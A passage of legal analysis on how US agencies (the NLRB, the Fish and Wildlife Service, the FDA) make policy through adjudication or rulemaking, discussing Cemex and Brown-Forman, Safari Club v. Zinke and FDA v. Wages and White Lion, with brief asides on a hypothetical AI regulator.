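| February 2018 | The Board withdraws Hy-Brand because one member had a conflict of interest | 3 to 0 | Yes |
| February 2020 | The Board issues a rule | 3 to 0 | No |
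| October 2023 | The Board issues a replacement rule | 3 to 1 | Yes, but the rule never takes effect |
| March 2024 | A federal court in Texas strikes down the replacement | – | No |

The 2020 rule requires a company to exercise "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of employment, as quoted in HR Law Watch's *NLRB Formally Withdraws Biden Era Joint Employer Standard* (2026). The Texas court ruled for the business groups that had challenged the 2023 rule, and the Board later dropped its appeal, according to JD Supra's *Labor Board Makes Business-Friendly Joint Employer Rule Official Again*. In February 2026 the Board formally restored the 2020 text, which Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) describes as a ministerial step with no practical effect.

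Both rules had the support of the party that held the majority at the time, so rulemaking did not remove politics from the question. Mark Gaston Pearce, a former chairman of the Board, and a co-author had made roughly this point in *Rulemaking Isn't The Answer To NLRB Policy Oscillation* (Pearce and Jaret, 2021).

Rules did slow the changes down. When the Board set the test by deciding cases, it changed three times in two and a half years. After the 2020 rule took effect, the same test stayed in force for at least six years, although Democrats held the majority for more than three of them. They could not repeal the rule in a single decision, so they had to propose a new one and read the comments, which took until October 2023. The test also lasted partly because the Texas court did not uphold the 2023 rule. If it had, companies would have had to learn a new test, and the current majority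 would probably be writing another.

The lawsuit also illustrates a weakness that ACUS identified in 1991, when it advised Congress to send every early challenge to a Board rule to a single proceeding in an appeals court. Lubbers repeated the advice in 2010, partly to stop challengers from shopping for a friendly trial judge. Congress had not acted by the time business groups challenged the 2023 rule in Texas, where one judge could strike it down for the whole country. The 2020 rule is not entirely secure either. In March 2026 a large service workers' union was challenging it in a federal appeals court, according to *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action* (James and Blakely, 2026).

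A decision carries less risk for the Board than a rule does. An employer that wins on appeal escapes the order against it, but the Board can keep applying the same policy in other parts of the country, as it did with managerial employees after losing in the Eighth Circuit. Lawyers call this nonacquiescence, and Baver, in *Setting Labor Policy Prospectively*, counts it among the problems with the Board's reliance on adjudication. It also gives the Board a practical reason to avoid rules. In August 2023, two months before issuing the joint-employer rule that never took effect, the same Democratic majority used a single case, Cemex, to change how employers must respond to a union's demand for recognition.

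## Cemex, Brown-Forman and a standard the case did not need

The Labor Board did not need the standard it announced in Cemex. It had already decided under the old standard that the company must bargain with the union, and it acknowledged that the new standard added nothing to the company's obligations. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, refused to enforce an order that rested on the new standard alone. The ruling requires more of an agency than Chenery, Wyman-Gordon or Bell Aerospace did, and one of the three judges thought the majority had misread all three cases.

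### The older test for a bargaining order

Union organisers usually start by asking workers to sign authorisation cards, which name the union as their representative. The labour statute requires an employer to bargain with a union that most of its workers have chosen, but it does not specify how they must choose. The Board and the courts prefer a secret ballot, but they have had more trouble deciding what to do when an employer wins the ballot by breaking the law.

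The Supreme Court's answer in NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co. (1969) depends on how much damage the employer did:

- If the misconduct was so outrageous and pervasive that no fair election is possible, the Board may order the employer to bargain.
- If it was less pervasive but still tended to undermine the union's majority, the Board may do so only if the union once had majority support and the chance of a fair second election is slight.
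- If it was minor and had little effect on the election, the Board may not issue a bargaining order.

In the middle category the Board has to predict whether a second election could be fair, which means guessing how the employer would behave.

The Board had changed its policy on cards several times, always by deciding cases. From 1949 an employer needed a good-faith doubt about the union's majority before it could refuse to bargain. In 1966 the Board required its General Counsel to prove bad faith, and at the argument in Gissel it told the justices that it had abandoned the 1949 test. In Linden Lumber (1971) it held that an employer could refuse the cards and leave the union to ask for an election.

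### What the Board added in Cemex

Most of a group of workers at Cemex, a construction materials company, signed cards for the Teamsters union. The union lost the election a couple of months later, after the company threatened workers with adverse consequences if they unionised. The Board set the result aside and applied Gissel. It predicted that the company would meet a second election with "a similarly aggressive union-avoidance strategy" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026) and concluded that a bargaining order was "warranted, necessary, and appropriate".

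It could have stopped there. But the General Counsel had asked it to overrule Linden Lumber and bring back a version of the 1949 test, and the Board went on to announce a new standard in two parts:

1. When a union claims a majority and asks for recognition, the employer must recognise it or promptly ask the Board for an election, unless the union has already asked for one. Mondaq's *NLRB Bargaining Orders* gives the deadline as 14 days.
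2. If the employer then commits an unfair labour practice serious enough to set the election aside, the Board orders it to bargain. The Board no longer asks whether a second election could be fair.

The Board adopted the second part mainly to deter employers from breaking the law to win elections. Under Gissel, an employer that did so often risked nothing worse than another election, and the Board thought "decades of experience" had shown that this threat was too weak. The Board then applied the new standard to Cemex as well, noting that the company had committed no additional violation under it and owed no "additional remedial obligation".

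### The raise at the distillery

The case that tested this standard began at the Woodford Reserve bourbon distillery in Versailles, Kentucky. Its owner, Brown-Forman, paid the workers there substantially less than rival distilleries did. In May 2022 the company gave everyone a raise of $1 an hour and told them to expect nothing more until the next financial year. By 8 October a majority of the production workers had signed cards for the Teamsters.

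The company then announced a raise of $4 an hour, the first time it had given the distillery's workers two general raises in one year. It extended merit raises to new and recently promoted staff and relaxed its policy on taking holiday in December. A week before the vote, managers handed out bottles of bourbon. The union lost 45 to 14.

An employer may not grant benefits to discourage support for a union. Researchers have questioned the Board's assumption that such benefits change votes, but the evidence at Brown-Forman was fairly direct. One worker asked for his union card back, and another said he was taking "the bribe". All three appeals judges agreed that the company had broken the law.

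They disagreed about the remedy. An administrative law judge had recommended a bargaining order under both Gissel and Cemex. In December 2024 the Board adopted the recommendation but said in a footnote that it was not relying on Gissel. This was consistent with Cemex, in which the Board had said it would no longer use Gissel orders, but it was risky. Under the first Chenery decision, a court could uphold the order only on the ground the Board had given, so the order would fail if the court rejected the Cemex standard.

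### Why the majority refused to enforce the order

Judge David McKeague, joined by Judge Richard Griffin, wrote the majority opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB* (2026). McKeague accepted that the Board may announce new standards in its decisions and follow them in later cases. But he held that it may create a standard this way only to resolve the dispute in front of it, and he found that the Board had not done so in *Cemex*.

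He objected first that the standard did not come from the facts of the case. The Board had faulted Gissel for failing to protect workers' free choice and deter misconduct, but eleven pages earlier it had said that a Gissel order would do both at Cemex. Its complaint had to come from other cases, as the Board confirmed when it cited decades of experience.

McKeague also objected that the standard did nothing for the parties. The Board wanted to deter other employers from breaking the law before future elections. He thought this a proper aim for a rule but not for a decision, because the statute gives the Board power to decide cases so that it can undo the effects of particular violations. The same court had held in 1972 that the Board could not impose sanctions solely to deter future violations.

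The Board replied that the new standard was an alternative ground for the order against Cemex. McKeague answered that applying a standard afterwards does not cure a defect in how the agency made it. He noted that the Board had finished its Gissel analysis before it reached a separate part of the decision headed "New Standard".

Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects the NLRB's Cemex Bargaining Order Standard* (2026), from a law firm that filed a brief for employer groups, describes the problem as a standard "unnecessary to resolve the dispute". The phrase is useful shorthand for a slightly looser test in the opinion. McKeague did not object to Alstate Maintenance (2019), in which the Board modified a standard and reached the result it would have reached anyway. On his reading, the facts in Alstate had exposed a weakness in the old standard. A new standard therefore need not change the outcome,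 but it must help the agency deal with the case before it. Cemex failed this test because the Board had said that the old standard worked perfectly well there.

McKeague did not decide whether the Board could adopt the same standard by rule. He doubted that making a bargaining order the default was consistent with the law's preference for elections, but left that question "for another day".

### Judge Mathis's dissent

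Judge Andre Mathis would have enforced the order. He thought an agency can lawfully make policy in a decision if it applies the policy to the parties, and that the Board had applied the Cemex standard to Cemex. In his view, it made no legal difference that the Board did so in a separate part of the opinion.

He also argued that the standard was related to the dispute. The General Counsel had asked for it, the company had opposed it, and the Board had ruled on their arguments, which is how adjudication normally works. One Board member had dissented in Cemex on many grounds but had not suggested that the Board needed to make a rule.

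This argument is less convincing than it sounds because the General Counsel, though independent of the Board, is the agency's own prosecutor. If her request were enough to make a question part of the dispute, the agency could bring almost any general policy into almost any case.

Mathis was more persuasive about experience. Under Fox, an agency that changes its policy must give good reasons for the new one. It can hardly explain why a 50-year-old test has failed by looking at only one employer, especially one against which the test worked. An agency that followed McKeague's advice too literally might leave out evidence a reviewing court would want to see.

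He disputed McKeague's description of the standard as a rigid formula. The Board had said it would still consider the number and severity of the violations, how close the vote was and how many workers were affected. In 2025 one of its administrative law judges had refused to issue a Cemex order where the violations were "isolated and minimal".

Mathis pointed out that the majority had not cited a single case in which a court struck down a policy made by decision as improper rulemaking. McKeague could have cited the Ninth Circuit's 1981 ruling for an Oregon car dealer, but he did not mention it. In Kindred Nursing (2013), the Sixth Circuit itself had let the Board adopt a generally applicable standard by decision. McKeague set that case aside partly because the employer there had barely argued the point. Mathis replied that Brown-Forman had spent only four pages on it across two briefs.

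Because Mathis would have upheld the standard, he had to consider its retroactive effect, which the majority did not address. Brown-Forman gave its raises in 2022, before the Board decided Cemex in August 2023. Mathis saw no injustice in applying the standard to those raises, because the Board had only imposed a harsher remedy for something already unlawful. Coca-Cola had followed settled law when it filled its strikers' jobs, but no earlier policy had allowed Brown-Forman to buy votes. He added that an ordinary remedy would achieve little at the distillery, since the Board could not take the raises back before a second vote.

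### Whether the Supreme Court requires a standard to be needed

Both judges relied on the same three Supreme Court cases. None of those cases involved a standard that an agency had applied but did not need:

| Agency decision | Did the agency apply the new standard to the party before it? | Did the result depend on it? | What the court said about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Chenery order | Yes | Yes | Lawful |
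| Excelsior | No | No | Unlawful, according to six justices |
| Bell Aerospace | Yes | Yes | The Board could reconsider the buyers' status without a rule |
| Cemex | Yes | No | Unlawful, according to the Sixth Circuit |

The second Chenery opinion gives McKeague some support. In it, Justice Murphy considered whether the SEC had drawn its conclusions from the particular facts, and none of his three reasons for proceeding case by case fits Cemex well. Employer misconduct was foreseeable, and the Board had half a century of experience with Gissel orders. But Murphy preferred rules without requiring them, and the order he upheld rested on the SEC's general experience of reorganisations. It is hard to see why the Board could not also rely on its experience of other cases.

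Justice Fortas's phrase in Wyman-Gordon about policies "applied and announced" in decided cases favours Mathis if read literally. McKeague also quoted Justice Black's warning against enforcing a standard "not adopted as an incident to the decision of a case". That warning comes closest to the majority's test, but Black thought that even Excelsior met this requirement, so the Cemex standard would surely meet it too.

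Mathis also pointed out that in Wyman-Gordon the Supreme Court had upheld the order although most justices thought the earlier decision unlawful, and he asked why the same should not happen here. McKeague answered that the list requirement had an independent justification and the Court's approval, whereas the order against Brown-Forman rested only on Cemex. That seems right. In Wyman-Gordon, Fortas had been sure that the Board would demand the list again. By 2026 the Board had new members from the other party, and nobody could be as sure that they would choose a bargaining order.

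McKeague's use of Bell Aerospace is the weakest part of his opinion. He read the case as limiting policymaking by decision to standards that would not "have more than marginal utility", and objected that the Cemex standard was far more useful than that. Justice Powell used that phrase only about a general standard for buyers. He did not say that a standard announced in a decision becomes unlawful if it proves widely useful. But McKeague was right that Powell had left room for courts to find an abuse of discretion.

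So none of the three cases requires a new standard to be necessary to the result. The better defence of the majority is that, without some such requirement, the Supreme Court's objection to Excelsior would mean very little. An agency could decide a case under the old standard, announce a new one for everyone else, and add a sentence saying the party would also have lost under the new one.

Cemex's own case illustrates the danger. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the bargaining order against the company, over a dissent by Judge Richard Clifton. The court left the new standard undecided because Gissel was enough to support the order. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to take the case, as reported in Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. Cemex, unlike Excelsior, had a strong reason to appeal, but after more than three years it still had no ruling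 on the standard named after it.

The Board could have avoided McKeague's main objection by leaving out its Gissel analysis. The order against Cemex would then have depended on the new standard, and the Ninth Circuit would have had to rule on it. The Board would also have risked losing the order. It is reasonable for an agency to take that risk when it makes general policy in one company's case, because a court then has to rule on the policy.

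This requirement is not very hard to meet, though. The result in Brown-Forman did depend on the new standard, but McKeague complained that the Board had merely cited Cemex and had not explained why the facts at the distillery called for a different standard. If the Board had given its reasons again, tied them to the raise and the bourbon, and dealt with Brown-Forman's objections, the procedural argument against it would have been much weaker. An agency that did this in its next suitable case could probably satisfy the Sixth Circuit without inviting public comment.

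An AI regulator deciding on a safety case would usually pass this test easily, because it cannot approve or refuse an application without deciding how much evidence is enough. Anything it added beyond that could be challenged. Suppose it found that two independent testing teams were enough for one developer's model, then wrote that every developer must use three from now on. If it later refused another developer solely because of that requirement, that developer would have a good argument under Brown-Forman. McKeague's point about deterrence would help the developer less, because it rests on the Board's limited power to remedy violations, whereas a licensing agency exists largely to prevent future harm.

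### What Loper Bright changes

McKeague cited Loper Bright for the principle that judges must determine "the boundaries of the delegated authority" for themselves. He treated the line between deciding cases and making rules as one of those boundaries, so he gave no deference to the Board's view that it had stayed on the right side of that line.

Mathis agreed that courts no longer defer to the Board's interpretation of the labour statute. He thought this irrelevant, because Congress plainly gave the Board power both to issue rules and to decide cases, and the Supreme Court had long read the statute as letting the Board choose between them. He quoted Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington, who wrote in 2025 that it would "blink reality" to expect Loper Bright to end the Board's policymaking by decision.

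Loper Bright entitles a court to decide what Congress meant by adjudication, but it does not answer that question. Bell Aerospace had already answered much of it, and Loper Bright did not overrule that case. McKeague's result depends much more on how he read the older decisions than on anything the Court said in 2024.

Loper Bright probably matters more to the content of the Board's decisions. In July 2026 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit used it to reject the "successor bar", the Board's practice of protecting unions from removal after a business changes hands. The panel found the practice contrary to the statute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says NLRB 'Successor Bar' Conflicts With Labor Law*. *NLRB Urges Full DC Circ. To Respect Its Policy Views* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board asked the full court in September to reconsider a recent decision limiting deference to the Board's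 legal views, which appears to be the same decision. Such a loss is more serious for an agency than the one in Brown-Forman, because an agency cannot adopt a policy that the statute forbids, even after public comment.

### The Board after the ruling

The Board told the Ninth Circuit that the Sixth Circuit's analysis was "flawed", and on 11 May 2026 it asked all the Sixth Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, according to Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex*. Mealey's *Rehearing Of Split 6th Circuit's Grant Of Distiller's NLRB Review Petition Sought* (2026) reports that the union made the same request.

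Brown-Forman opposed them in June, arguing that the ruling had neither created a split between the appeals courts nor conflicted with other courts' decisions (Mealey's, *Distiller Objects To Rehearing Of Split 6th Circuit’s NLRB Review Petition Grant*, 2026). The company was right about the Ninth Circuit, which had upheld the order against Cemex without relying on the new standard.

When a Board with a Republican majority defended a standard that Democrats had adopted, it was also defending its power to make policy by deciding cases. The new members would need that power if they wanted to reverse their predecessors' policies in the usual way.

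They could not do so at first. In St. John's College the Board declined to consider an employer's argument that it should overrule Cemex, but it softened the first part of the standard by letting employers ask for an election after the 14 days had passed. In another recent case, Mondaq reports, the two Republican members followed a Democratic precedent because they lacked the three votes that the Board traditionally requires to overrule one.

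In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican to the Board. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the Board would begin rethinking "a pile of union-friendly precedents". The Board's first reversal, in September, concerned discipline for workers who lose their temper on picket lines, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The Board does not appear to have overruled Cemex by early December.

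If the new majority wants to restore Gissel by decision, it will have to choose its case carefully, because an employer whose misconduct justified a bargaining order under either standard would recreate the problem the Board had in Cemex. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, the safest choice would be an employer that broke the law before one election but could probably hold a fair second one, because Cemex would require that employer to bargain and Gissel would not.

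## Safari Club v. Zinke and findings that cover every applicant

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (the Service) decides whether hunters may bring home parts of protected animals. In 2014 and 2015 it announced that it could not find that hunting elephants in Zimbabwe helped the species survive, which barred every hunter from importing elephants killed there into the United States. The Service called these findings adjudications, even though it had no party's case in front of it. The SEC, the FTC and the Labor Board each had at least one when they announced a general policy. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Service's findings were rules and needed public comment. The Service then began making such findings separately for each application, and in 2020 the same court allowed that practice.

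### The ban on Zimbabwe's elephants

The Service has listed the African elephant as threatened since 1978. Since 1992, its regulation has let hunters import an elephant trophy only if the Service determines that killing the animal "will enhance the survival of the species". A hunt can help the species because hunters' fees can pay for conservation.

The Service used to answer this question for a whole country at a time. *Safari Club International v. Zinke* (Edwards, 2017) describes a favourable finding for Zimbabwe in 1997, when the country had some of the best population data in Africa and its herds had grown from 46,000 elephants in 1980 to 66,000. That finding stood for almost 17 years.

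The Service reversed its earlier finding in a press release in April 2014. Surveys suggested that the elephant population had fallen from 84,416 in 2007 to 47,366 in 2012, but the Service gave more weight to its lack of information. The last documents it had received from Zimbabwe's government were three undated, unsigned papers sent in 2007. After reading new material from Zimbabwe, safari companies and conservation groups, the Service confirmed the ban that July. In March 2015 it extended the ban to that year's hunting season and all future ones.

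Safari Club International, a hunters' organisation, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) sued on behalf of members who had shot elephants in Zimbabwe and could not bring the trophies home. They argued that the Service had to allow imports if hunting benefited the species at all. Judge Harry Edwards rejected this argument, ruling that the Service could ask whether hunting helped on balance, considering poaching and the state of the herds, and could refuse imports for lack of evidence. The hunters won only their procedural argument on appeal.

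### Why the findings were rules

The Service argued that each finding came from an informal adjudication, in which it applied an existing standard to the facts about one country. The trial court agreed, and thought that an agency could adjudicate even with no application or dispute pending.

Edwards started from two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), officials had taxed the owners of property on particular streets, and the Court held that those owners were entitled to a hearing. In Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization (1915), officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city, and the Court required no hearing. The officials in Londoner had singled out particular owners on individual grounds, whereas raising every valuation was much closer to passing a law.

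The elephant findings resembled the second case. They covered all potential imports of hunted elephants from Zimbabwe and did not settle a dispute between named parties. They were also forward-looking, because they determined how the Service would decide applications it had not yet received. Edwards thought they fit the statutory definition of a rule "to a tee".

The Service issued its last finding in March 2015 but applied it to elephants shot from 1 January, so some hunters might already have had a trophy waiting to be imported. Edwards held that this did not make the finding retroactive, because issuing it had no immediate legal consequences for any specific person. But a hunter who had shot an elephant in February would have seen little difference between the finding and a refused permit, since the Service had already committed itself to refusing.

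Future effect does not separate rules from permits well, since a permit also operates only in the future, but the decision to grant one is an order. The lack of any application seems to have mattered more. Edwards distinguished two earlier cases in which the Service had made its findings while refusing a permit that someone had requested, and he noted that the Service had not claimed to be licensing anyone in 2014 or 2015.

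The Service relied on National Biodiesel Board v. EPA (2016). In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved a compliance plan from an association of Argentinian biofuel producers, and American producers called the approval a rule. The D.C. Circuit held that it was a straightforward adjudication, because it applied only to that association's programme and anyone else would have to apply separately. Edwards thought the case helped the hunters. He wrote that the result would have been entirely different if the EPA, with no application before it, had issued a press release binding itself to approve every future application from Argentinian producers.

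He also rejected the argument that the Service had left the standard unchanged. The statute defines a rule to include statements that "implement" or "interpret" law, so an agency can make a rule merely by announcing how an existing standard applies to a whole class of people. He added that the agency's label for its action did not matter, citing Wyman-Gordon and a 2005 decision in which his own court had treated nationwide permits for dredging as rules.

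The Service argued, as a fallback, that the lack of comment had hurt nobody, because it had published a notice in May 2014 and outsiders, including Safari Club, had sent it information. But in that notice the Service said only that it was "actively pursuing additional information" from Zimbabwe and unnamed "other sources", and the NRA had not responded. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, a complete failure to use notice and comment is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect, and challengers do not have to say what they would have added. Justice Fortas had been far more forgiving of the NLRB's failure to use rulemaking in Wyman-Gordon.

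### A finding about one state's courts

In *Yesler Terrace Community Council v. Cisneros*, the Ninth Circuit had already applied a similar test to a finding that looked more like a decision about one party. Public housing tenants can usually have an informal hearing before the local housing authority evicts them. Congress let authorities skip the hearing for tenants accused of drug offences and certain other crimes, but only where the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had determined that the state's courts gave tenants the basic elements of due process. In December 1991, HUD told the governor of Washington that his state's courts met this standard. Several housing authorities then changed their leases (Canby, 1994). In March 1992, Seattle's authority served an eviction notice on Marla Davison, a tenant, and told her that she would get no hearing.

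HUD argued that it had adjudicated because it had compared Washington's procedures with its list of due process requirements, much as a judge applies law to facts. Judge William Canby pointed out that the statute did not require HUD to make a determination, so HUD had also made a policy choice. He also rejected HUD's premise that the form of a proceeding settles whether it produces a rule, writing that "what counts is its effect".

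HUD had examined only Washington's procedures and had written to its governor, but the finding had no effect on the state itself. It affected tenants whom nobody could yet identify. All of them had a right to a hearing until the finding removed it for anyone accused of one of these crimes.

Canby's reasoning is useful because agencies can easily mistake the subject of a finding for the party to it. Zimbabwe was likewise the subject of the elephant findings, but hunters had to abide by them. Canby's opinion is slightly weaker authority than Safari Club on what the Administrative Procedure Act requires, because the Act exempts rules on public benefits from notice and comment. HUD had to follow that procedure only because it had committed to do so in its own regulations, which Canby interpreted using the Act's definitions.

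Judge Alex Kozinski dissented without reaching this question. Seattle had withdrawn its notice to Davison, and Tacoma had withdrawn one to another tenant, so he thought nobody before the court actually faced eviction for crime, and he would have waited for someone who did. Under his approach, a general finding could stay in force for a long time before anyone could challenge how the agency had made it.

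### The move to single applications

In late 2017, before Edwards ruled that December, the Service reversed its position on Zimbabwe. It found, again without public comment, that hunting there did enhance the survival of elephants and lions. Conservation groups sued, partly on the same procedural ground that the hunters were using against the earlier ban.

Edwards had sent the hunters' case back so that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service could begin a rulemaking. Instead, the Service's principal deputy director withdrew the findings for Zimbabwe and a list of others in a memo dated 1 March, *Withdrawal of Certain Findings for ESA-listed Species Taken as Sport-hunted Trophies* (2018). The withdrawn findings covered elephants, lions and an antelope called the bontebok in six countries. From then on, the Service would decide the question afresh for each application, though it would still use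 the information behind the old findings "as appropriate".

The conservation groups objected that little had changed, because new permits often repeated the wording of the 2017 findings. In *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt*, Silberman (2020) rejected their challenge because the 2017 findings no longer had any legal effect, which left the court nothing to strike down. An agency that uses information already in its files to decide a new application is following "standard agency practice" and does not revive a finding it has withdrawn.

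The groups mainly argued that the Service needed public comment to withdraw its findings, as it normally would to repeal a properly made rule. But the Service had never put these findings out for comment, and Judge Laurence Silberman saw no reason to give an illegal "non-rule rule" that protection. He warned other agencies that they would still need comment to repeal an entire properly made rule if a court had struck down only part of it or sent it back only for a better explanation.

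The remaining issue was the switch to case-by-case decisions. Silberman wrote that agencies have "virtually unlimited discretion" over which procedure to use, unless their own statutes restrict it. He cited Bell Aerospace, which had not gone quite that far. Friends of Animals, one of the groups, based its claim that a rule was required on the Endangered Species Act, not the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Endangered Species Act tells the government to protect threatened species by issuing regulations. Silberman answered that the Service could issue a regulation that left individual decisions for later.

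So the Service may rely on the same facts in one application after another. The court did not decide whether findings that the Service repeats in every permit are rules. Silberman said only that a group making that claim would have a "live controversy" for a court to hear. He also declined to consider whether the switch to deciding applications one at a time was a rule that required public comment, because Friends of Animals had left the point out of its complaint. Because the Service had withdrawn the 2017 findings, the court did not review whether the evidence supported them.

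### What outsiders lost and partly regained

Silberman doubted that the switch would lead to more hunting, since the Service had to apply the same standard either way. But the switch did make the Service harder to monitor, because it does not publish its individual findings in the Federal Register. The Center for Biological Diversity, which led the second lawsuit, said that its members would have to spend more time tracking permits to try to comment on them. Silberman held that this kind of harm to a group's advocacy did not entitle the group to sue over the switch. Friends of Animals could sue only because it had also described the extra cost of getting information for its work educating the public.

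After losing in court, Friends of Animals asked the Service in May 2021 to restore the 2015 ban through rulemaking. The Service responded with a broader rule that did not restore the ban. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Revision to the Section 4(d) Rule for the African Elephant* (2024) requires a country whose hunting trophies go to the United States to certify each year how its elephants are faring and how it manages hunting. The Service still decides each hunter's application separately, but now uses criteria that anyone could comment on.

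The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service received more than 130,000 comments on the proposed rule, including four letter-writing campaigns with over 111,000 signatures, according to its question-and-answer page *4(d) Rule for African Elephants*. Campaign letters rarely give an agency much new information, but the Service did change some details before it finished the rule. For instance, it dropped a proposed requirement that all the meat from a hunt go to local communities after recognising that some hunting areas have no inhabitants.

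### One judgement for everyone, or the same one in every file

Every hunter's file raises much the same question because the number of elephants in Zimbabwe is the same for all of them, so the Service could well give the same answer each time. It needs public comment to give that answer once for everybody with no application before it, but apparently not to repeat it in a hundred separate files. That could change if someone wins the argument that Silberman left open.

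The difference has practical effects. A hunter who applies can send in a newer survey, and a court can check whether the Service gave a sensible reason for rejecting it. But that protects only people who want a permit. Someone who thinks the Service is approving too many permits has no guaranteed right to take part in another person's application, and would need to object to each permit separately.

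Not every agency can choose between making a finding case by case and making it once for everyone. HUD could hardly have made its finding tenant by tenant, because Congress had asked it about the courts of a whole jurisdiction, and local authorities carried out the evictions. A licensing agency usually can choose, and an AI regulator that ruled out a type of safeguard for all developers before any of them had applied would be giving up the easier route of deciding case by case.

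An agency that takes the easier route should still keep an open mind about each application. Edwards objected to the elephant findings partly because they bound the Service in advance. If officials refused to read a hunter's new survey because they had settled the matter in someone else's case, they would be treating the earlier decision much as the Labor Board's regional director treated Excelsior, and a court could reasonably conclude that they had in effect made another country-wide finding. The safer practice is to reuse the earlier evidence, leave the conclusion open, and respond to whatever the new applicant submits.

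## FDA v. Wages and White Lion and evidence standards set in product decisions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, food and tobacco, decided applications to sell e-cigarettes individually from the start, whereas the Fish and Wildlife Service turned to separate applications only after a court objected to its country-wide findings. In August and September 2021 the FDA refused more than a million flavoured products, largely because their applications lacked the same evidence. The makers complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court rejected most of that complaint in 2025 but did not decide whether the FDA should have made a rule, and the appeals courts now disagree on that question.

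### The test that every product must pass

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 forbids the sale of any tobacco product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007, unless the FDA authorises it. The FDA must refuse unless the applicant shows that the product "would be appropriate for the protection of the public health". As the Supreme Court explained in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the FDA has to weigh the chance that smokers will switch from cigarettes to the product against the chance that people who use no tobacco will start. It may rely on "well-controlled investigations" or on other "valid scientific evidence" that it finds sufficient. The Act does not specify how much evidence is sufficient, so the FDA had to decide that when the first applications arrived.

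E-cigarettes were still new to the American market when Congress wrote the Act. In 2016, the FDA issued a rule that extended the Act to e-cigarettes, which made almost all of those then on sale illegal. The agency delayed enforcement so that manufacturers could apply for authorization. The application deadline changed several times before a federal court set it at 9 September 2020. More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products.

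### How the evidence standard emerged

Before the deadline, the FDA gave makers much advice but few commitments. At a public meeting in October 2018, it told them it required "no specific studies". In guidance in 2019, it accepted that little research might exist on such new products and said it did not expect long-term studies. Makers could cite published research if they explained why it applied to their product, but the FDA warned that literature reviews were "a less robust form of support". That year it also proposed a rule on what an application had to contain.

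On 9 July 2021, with millions of applications waiting, the FDA set out a much simpler test in an internal memorandum. An application for a flavoured product had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to different products by chance, nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. On 17 August a second memorandum allowed other kinds of study if they could reliably detect changes in behaviour and compared users of flavoured products with users of tobacco-flavoured ones. The FDA rescinded the second memorandum on 25 August.

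The next day the FDA announced its first refusals, for about 55,000 flavoured products from three companies. It said the missing evidence "would likely be" a trial or a cohort study, though it remained open to other evidence that was robust and reliable enough. By its own estimate, it refused 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products in this first wave. It did not adopt the final version of its rule on applications until 5 October. It also authorised its first e-cigarette that month, a Vuse device with tobacco-flavoured cartridges.

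Two of the companies the FDA refused were Triton Distribution, the trading name of Wages and White Lion Investments, and Vapetasia. Both made liquids for refillable devices, in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry", and had applied on the last possible day. They and other small companies had paid for a review of the scientific literature, but it weakened their case because it concluded that there was "not enough evidence" to say whether flavours help people quit. Vapetasia also sent a survey in which about 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them stop smoking, but the FDA found that the survey was not tied closely enough to Vapetasia's own products.

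### The makers' claim and the Fifth Circuit

The two companies argued that the FDA had told them one thing and then done another on four subjects:

| Subject | What the FDA said before the deadline | What it did in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | It required no specific studies | It refused products without a trial, a cohort study or other robust evidence |
| Comparisons | Applicants could choose which products to compare with theirs, if they justified the choice | It looked for a benefit over tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes |
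| Devices | It would act first against flavoured cartridges, which it said young people preferred | It refused flavoured liquids for refillable devices as well |
| Marketing plans | Plans to keep the products away from minors were "critical" | It did not evaluate the plans |

A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the FDA in 2022. The full court ruled against the agency in January 2024 by ten votes to six (The Volokh Conspiracy, *En Banc Fifth Circuit Rejects FDA's Vaping Regulation "Surprise Switcheroo"*). Oldham (2024) wrote for the majority in *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* that the FDA had given no fair notice of its requirements, had changed its position, and had blamed the companies for relying on its guidance in good faith. The FDA's lawyers argued that reviewers had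 at least seen summaries of the marketing plans. Oldham rejected this as an explanation made up for the lawsuit, which the first Chenery decision does not allow.

In a footnote he added that the FDA had in effect banned flavours by refusing every applicant, avoiding the public comment that the Tobacco Control Act requires for a general standard on tobacco products. The footnote did not affect the outcome, but manufacturers later built on its argument.

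### The test for a change of position

The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside on 2 April 2025. Justice Samuel Alito thought all the Fifth Circuit's complaints came down to one concern, that an agency should not mislead the people it regulates, and that the existing test for a change of position already dealt with it. The test has two steps:

1. Did the agency change an existing policy? It did if it acted inconsistently with an earlier position, reversed its former view or disavowed an earlier decision.
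2. If so, did it meet the conditions of the 2009 Fox decision, by acknowledging the change, giving good reasons for it and considering whether people had seriously relied on the old policy?

The FDA had taken its earlier positions only in nonbinding guidance. The Court had usually applied the test to positions taken more formally, such as in a regulation. Alito assumed that the test also covered guidance because neither side raised the point. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) lists this among the matters he left unsettled. A company that relies on an agency's informal advice therefore cannot be sure of even the limited protection the test offers.

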